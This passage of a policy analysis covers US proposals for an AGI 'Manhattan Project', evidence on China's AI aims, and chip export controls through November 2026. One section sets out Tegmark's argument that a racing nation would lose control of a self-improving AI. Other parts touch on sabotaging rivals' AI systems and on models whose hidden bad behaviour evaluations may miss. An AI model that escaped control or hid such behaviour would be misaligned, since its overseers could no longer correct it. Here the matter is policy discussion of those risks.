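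"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that a Chinese bid for AI dominance would face the same threat of sabotage as an American one, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommended that Washington make that deterrent reliable, keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states, and strengthen the country's own economy and chip supply.

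In its main proposal, SCSP called for "Manhattan-styled" programmes and American dominance, but its chairman and funder, Schmidt, argued that an open attempt at dominance would invite sabotage. Schmidt and his co-authors also favoured remote sites for data centres, so that an attack would not hit a city, while SCSP wanted a cluster beside the capital.

SCSP and the paper were much closer on methods. Both called for controls on the spread of dangerous AI and for the means to disable a rival's systems. SCSP, however, treated attack as something the United States might do to others, and defence mainly as preventing theft, with sabotage as one item under cybersecurity. The paper assumes that both countries can attack. If that is right, more moonshots give China more targets without removing its motive to attack. The argument depends on each side being able to detect the other's progress and judge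 when to act, which is harder with software than with missile silos.

Schmidt wrote the paper under his own name, so it did not change SCSP's position. He moved further from the memo in August 2025, in a New York Times article with Selina Xu, who works on China and AI in his office. They wrote that Silicon Valley was too focused on AGI and was neglecting what existing AI could do. They thought China was paying more attention to practical uses.

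### Is China racing to AGI?

The China commission and SCSP both assumed that China was trying to build AGI first. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters on the day the commission released its 2024 report that "China is racing towards AGI". The report, nearly 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it. It documents Beijing's older and separate ambition to lead the world in AI. The 2017 plan behind that ambition set a target of one trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030, which is large for an industry but very small for a technology that is supposed to do all human intellectual work.

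As evidence, SCSP named two institutes as national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which does basic research and trains researchers, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which draws on cognitive science and neuroscience. It also noted that China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022 and had more than three million 5G base stations. The institutes show that China supports some researchers who want to build general AI, but not that it has a crash programme. The electricity and base stations would be just as useful for ordinary AI in factories and phones.

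Part of the trouble is that the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which appears in the second institute's name, can be translated as either "AGI" or "general AI". *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), written for the China commission, distinguished AGI as the commission had defined it from what Chinese documents call "general AI". In Chinese official use, the term means AI with broad abilities that need not match human intelligence, and planners want to adapt it to particular industries to raise productivity. A Chinese official who promises progress in it may therefore mean only better software for factories. The commission published this distinction 16 months after recommending a race to AGI.

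Chan told a House committee more bluntly in April 2026 that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". They wanted AI in manufacturing, health care, education, government services and the armed forces. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talked about AGI, but they had far less money and computing power than their American competitors. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan did see a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but its purpose was to make the country self-sufficient in chips, and American export controls had done much to speed it up.

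It is less clear why Beijing has taken this course. Luong left open whether it was a real preference or a way of coping with a shortage of chips. If the shortage is the only reason, China might change course once it has the chips. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says AGI is already rising among Beijing's priorities, though it is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley and may never become one.

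The public evidence therefore does not support Helberg's statement as he made it in 2024. Kuiken's argument is stronger because it never relied on evidence of a Chinese programme. He wanted the United States to plan for a surprise. That is a reasonable rule for intelligence and contingency planning but a weak basis for declaring a national race, since the declaration itself gives Beijing a reason to start racing. A Chinese planner who followed the same rule after reading the 2024 report would have had more reason for alarm than Kuiken did.

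Even if the race to AGI is real, winning it might bring less than the two bodies expected. CNAS argued that building AGI first would not automatically bring dominance, because the winner would still have to use the technology in its economy and armed forces at an acceptable cost. Chinese policy aims for this kind of broad adoption.

### The risk of losing control

Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the project whether or not China was competing. The day after the report came out, he called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that a system better than humans at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very fast. In his view, nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, or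 how to give it human goals reliably. A race would leave no time to find out and would push each side to hand over more decisions to the AI, so the winning country would not control the system it had built. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" instead: powerful systems for science, industry and defence that stay under human direction.

Tegmark overstated parts of his criticism. He accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but its recommendation does not discuss control. Experts also disagree more than he acknowledged about how fast a system could improve itself and how hard it would be to control. His argument still holds without certainty, because a substantial chance of losing control would be enough reason for a national programme to settle safety conditions first.

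When Axios raised the objection with Kuiken, he replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one, and that there were risks along the way which "we're gonna have to confront". His reply is a good answer to the fear that China might misuse AGI, but it does not address Tegmark's point, because an AI that nobody can control is equally dangerous whichever government has it.

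Kuiken's other remark, that everyone is heading for AGI anyway, gives supporters a better reply. If companies will build it with or without a Manhattan Project, refusing to fund one does not prevent the danger. A government programme could at least require tight security and thorough testing, and a country with a comfortable lead could slow down when a system behaved badly, which is harder for private companies in close competition.

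The reply works only if the programme has such terms and the government is willing to give up some of its lead to enforce them. The China commission asked for neither. SCSP's rules were mostly about keeping AGI away from thieves and rivals, and its memo mentions "safe and controllable" AGI only once, as the aim of the institute in Beijing. SCSP could have started from the AI commission's advice on testing, which many of its staff had helped produce. The memo cites the 2021 report only for the threats that hostile AI might pose.

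## What followed: AGI policy, chips and open models, 2025 to November 2026

By the end of November 2026 the US government had not started a national programme to build AGI. It had created bodies to plan for advanced AI and coordinate policy on it, and had funded the use of AI in science. The China commission's public proposals had turned to chips, data and Chinese open-weight models.

### What became of the AGI proposals

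The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not use the term AGI. It aimed to speed up data centre construction, encourage American open-weight models, sell American AI to allies and deny advanced compute to adversaries. An order on faster federal permits for data centres came out the same day, and the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists it among the main measures. The order addressed the slow permits that SCSP had hoped to avoid by building on a military base, but it applied to data centres in general and did not create a government AGI project.

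The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee deals explicitly with AGI. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the defense secretary to set it up under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess how adversaries might use AGI, and work out how the Pentagon should adopt and govern it. SCSP's chief executive had asked whether the government was ready for AGI, and the committee takes up that question. It does not carry out the China commission's recommendation to build AGI, because its job is only to plan for it.

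The Energy Department's Genesis Mission looks more like a Manhattan Project, and Trump compared the two in his order of 24 November 2025. The mission joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. By July 2026 the agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The China commission had asked for a race to one goal, whereas Genesis supports hundreds of separate uses of AI. Genesis has more in common with the AI commission's 2021 plan for civilian research, though its funding is much smaller.

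In autumn 2026 the administration adopted the language of a race to superintelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The government now says on its website that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. Because the new term covers everything agencies used to call AI, the slogan does not commit anyone to building a system smarter than people.

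Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). On 15 October the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology.

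The Force is similar in form to the six-month steering committee that SCSP proposed, which would also have reported to the president. But SCSP's committee was meant to start several AGI projects, and the Force has none. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force would commission a study of AI risks and build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is closer to the danger of losing control of AI than anything in the China commission's AGI recommendation. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and the safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

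### Deny, rent, enforce: the China commission in 2025

The China commission made 28 recommendations in November 2025. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes proposals on chips, quantum computing and manufacturing, but no AGI programme. One further recommendation, on technology competition with China, is classified. The commission also proposed a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, similar in ambition to its 2024 call for an AGI programme, with funding, laboratories and a software institute. It chose to assume that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had reasoned similarly about AGI.

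On chips, the commission wanted Congress to require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, to apply a policy of denial to every item under a presumption of denial for China. Under a presumption, a company can still argue that its sale deserves a licence. Breaking Defense (2025) described the stricter standard as barring exports that officials consider potentially harmful to national security. Arguments about lost revenue or a friendly customer would then count for much less.

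The commission proposed moving from a "sell" model to a "rent" model for powerful chips that the rules did not prohibit outright. BIS would set a performance threshold, and Chinese customers could use chips above it only through the cloud. Providers would have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity, such as signs of military use. Renting lets the provider keep the hardware and cut a customer off, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip in a Chinese data centre. But a Chinese developer could still train a competitive model on rented chips, and a provider cannot easily tell what a customer's computation is for.

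The commission also wanted to combine BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office, the Pentagon's technology security agency and part of the State Department into a single economic statecraft agency. It would have direct access to intelligence and law enforcement powers, and would answer to one cabinet member or the president. The commission thought that China and Russia evaded controls partly because nobody in Washington was clearly responsible for enforcing them. It expected the merger to take years, so in the meantime it asked for tracking technology in controlled chips, an intelligence unit inside BIS and rewards for whistleblowers.

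The administration instead loosened its limits on chip sales to China. It had blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In December, a month after the commission asked for a policy of denial, it approved exports of Nvidia's second most advanced chip, The News reported. That chip was the H200, from the Hopper family. Trump still wanted to keep the newer Blackwell chips out of China, so the limit depended on a chip's generation and would shift as Nvidia released new ones.

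### The argument of "Two Loops"

In March 2026 the China commission published a paper in which its analyst Ngor Luong questioned how much chip controls could achieve on their own. Luong described two self-reinforcing loops. In the digital loop, Chinese developers publish their models and charge little for using them. Many people adopt and adapt the models, which helps the developers improve them and attracts more users. In the physical loop, companies use the models in factories, warehouses and robots. This work produces data that nobody can scrape from the internet, and the data makes later models better at the same work.

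Export controls mainly affect the digital loop, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. They affect the physical loop much less, because a factory can run a small or efficient model on modest hardware, and the company owns the data the factory collects. Beijing encourages this by officially treating data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and letting companies list it as an asset on their balance sheets.

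Luong's figures show how much Chinese developers had achieved with less compute. The largest American training run in the comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much compute as the run for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Yet in January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite of benchmarks, and it cost $1.20 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2. Developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

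The evidence is better for the digital loop than for the physical one. Counts of variants and prices show that people use Chinese models, but not that factory data has made those models better. Luong wrote only that the advantage "may compound". In August 2025, Eric Schmidt, who founded SCSP, and Selina Xu had made a similar point about China's practical uses of AI, so Schmidt and the China commission's staff were worried about the same weakness in a strategy built around AGI.

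In November, a joint congressional report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) gave a different explanation, finding that much of China's progress rested on capabilities that Chinese developers had extracted from American models. A developer can do this by collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. If extraction explains much of the progress, Chinese developers still depend on leading American models, and blocking extraction could slow them more than discouraging use of their models would. Blocking extraction would not affect data from Chinese factories. The committee also agreed with Luong that Chinese models spread because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best.

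China may not keep its models open indefinitely. A USCC bulletin of 10 November 2026 described proposed Chinese rules that would restrict exports of frontier AI models. If China applied them to model weights, it would gain control over its best technology but lose some of the foreign adoption that drives the digital loop. The physical loop inside China could continue as before.

### The report of November 2026

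The China commission released its next annual report on 18 November 2026, with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as priorities. The main account of its AI proposals is *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), by Radio Free Asia, a US-funded outlet whose full funding the commission had asked Congress to restore a year earlier. The article describes measures on chips, Chinese models and data, but no AGI programme. It covers only some of the 30 recommendations, so it does not show whether the commission formally dropped its 2024 call for such a programme.

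The chip proposal would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To sell advanced AI chips to China, a company would have to prove that the sale did not take manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needed. The test covers advanced wafers, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, all of which can be in short supply. An older AI chip that poses less military risk than the newest one may still use memory and packaging that could have gone into a chip for an American data centre.

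The Commerce Department had put a similar condition into its January 2026 rule for chips like the H200, which made exporters certify that American customers had enough supply. The commission's version would give the condition the force of law. Unlike the policy of denial, a supply test allows some exports, and it gets weaker as factories expand, even if the chips are just as useful to the Chinese military. The commission may have judged that Congress would more readily accept a rule that put American customers first than a ban.

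The commission proposed independent security assessments and time-limited authorisations for designated uses of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. The restrictions would have to fall on users, because a developer in China cannot control who downloads published weights. The commission also wanted better disclosure of where a model came from. Disclosure matters because a hospital, for example, could not rely on an assessment of the original model if a software supplier had retrained it and sold it under another name.

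A company that sends questions to a model on a server in China hands over its data, but one that runs the model's weights on its own computers need not. Running the model locally still leaves the risk that it writes insecure code or behaves badly in certain situations. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect such behaviour, and that much of the existing use is hard to track. Both problems limit how much an assessment can establish, though an authorisation that expires at least requires another review.

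Restrictions would also leave American users needing a replacement, and the committee found no competitive American open-weight model at the price buyers wanted, so its first group of recommendations was to build one. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In September, Williams (2026) also suggested in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing to a cheaper alternative. A government that shared this concern and SCSP's earlier worry about rivals misusing open models would want strong American open models to compete with China's, but would also worry about China downloading them.

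The data proposals come closest to a response to "Two Loops". An "American Data Initiative" would coordinate federal agencies' data management and identify valuable data. Companies would need people's active consent to use their personal data, and data brokers would need consent to sell or share it. Even with consent, brokers could not pass sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. These rules would protect Americans, but they cannot reduce what Chinese manufacturers learn from their own production lines. Only the initiative might add to the data available to American developers, and government records are a poor substitute for factory data.

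The commission called the gap in compute between the United States and China "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). Chips from Huawei and Cambricon lagged behind those of Nvidia and AMD, and China was also behind in memory, chipmaking tools and the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia chips. The commission found that China's military was trying to get around the controls.

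This is compatible with "Two Loops", since controls can hold back training without stopping deployment. The controls' share of the gap in compute is harder to establish. By Luong's figures, the big Chinese cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025, while four American companies invested at least $350 billion. Another estimate put Chinese spending at $98 billion. Some of the gap comes from this difference in spending, but Chinese companies might have spent more if they had been allowed to buy the best chips.

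### The rule on remote access

The commission also reported that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips in data centres in places such as Malaysia. Earlier rules restricted the physical sale of the chips to China but allowed Chinese developers to rent them abroad, as McQue (2026) explained in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close the gap. The commission's report came out three days later, so it cannot have prompted the rule, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments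 of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule will also make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

The commission's rental plan would have replaced sales with supervised rentals and given approved providers a standing exception to serve Chinese customers. For most of the following year the government did nearly the reverse, allowing sales of the H200 and leaving rentals in third countries largely unsupervised. The November rule brings rentals under licensing. If officials grant licences to trustworthy cloud companies and stop sales, the result will closely resemble the commission's plan. Nvidia's then interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the third quarter.

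A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, contributed to the pressure for the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, after the story broke. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

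That history supports the China commission's complaint about divided responsibility more strongly than it supports a merger. The Treasury had pressed for action against Megaspeed while Commerce delayed. In a single agency, a reluctant head could have held up the case with no rival department pushing for action.

### The case against tighter controls

Opponents of tighter controls, among them Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that chip controls push China to develop its own chips, much as Reinsch argued about controls on chipmaking machines. Nvidia also loses revenue, and Washington loses the leverage that comes from China's dependence. The opponents also doubt that a temporary lead in compute would make much difference. Anthropic and others disagree, because they expect AI systems to be building their own successors before long, which is known as recursive self-improvement. If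 the first country to reach that point pulls far ahead of the rest, a few years of extra compute could be worth almost any commercial cost, but if the effects are gradual, the long-term drawbacks of controls matter more. Supporters of controls add that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China is slower as well.

Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies under two scenarios. In the first, Trump lets Chinese customers rent compute through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the government enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

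| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. If strict controls did turn slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be about fivefold under either policy, but the United States would have had a much larger lead in 2027 with strict controls. Opponents of the controls would have to show that they sped up Chinese growth by more than this, or that the lost revenue and leverage outweighed the years of extra lead. Their case gets stronger after 2030, where the estimates stop, because a Chinese chip industry that no longer needed American products would be permanent.

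"Two Loops" supports another argument against the controls, though Luong did not make it. If cheap models and factory data matter more than training compute, a twelvefold lead in chips is a smaller advantage than it appears. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) similarly argues that closing the leaks does not fix the deeper problem of competitiveness. The controls could also prompt China to retaliate, and they burden third countries. Data centres in Malaysia or Brazil now need American permission to buy chips, while the administration is urging the world to adopt American AI.

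Rhodium Group thought the most likely outcome was a muddle between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House would prevent a firm choice. Huang's case supports that forecast. He resigned in November over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China; he told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy. The government issued the remote-access rule while he was out. Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days, citing input from senior levels of the government, and Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return.
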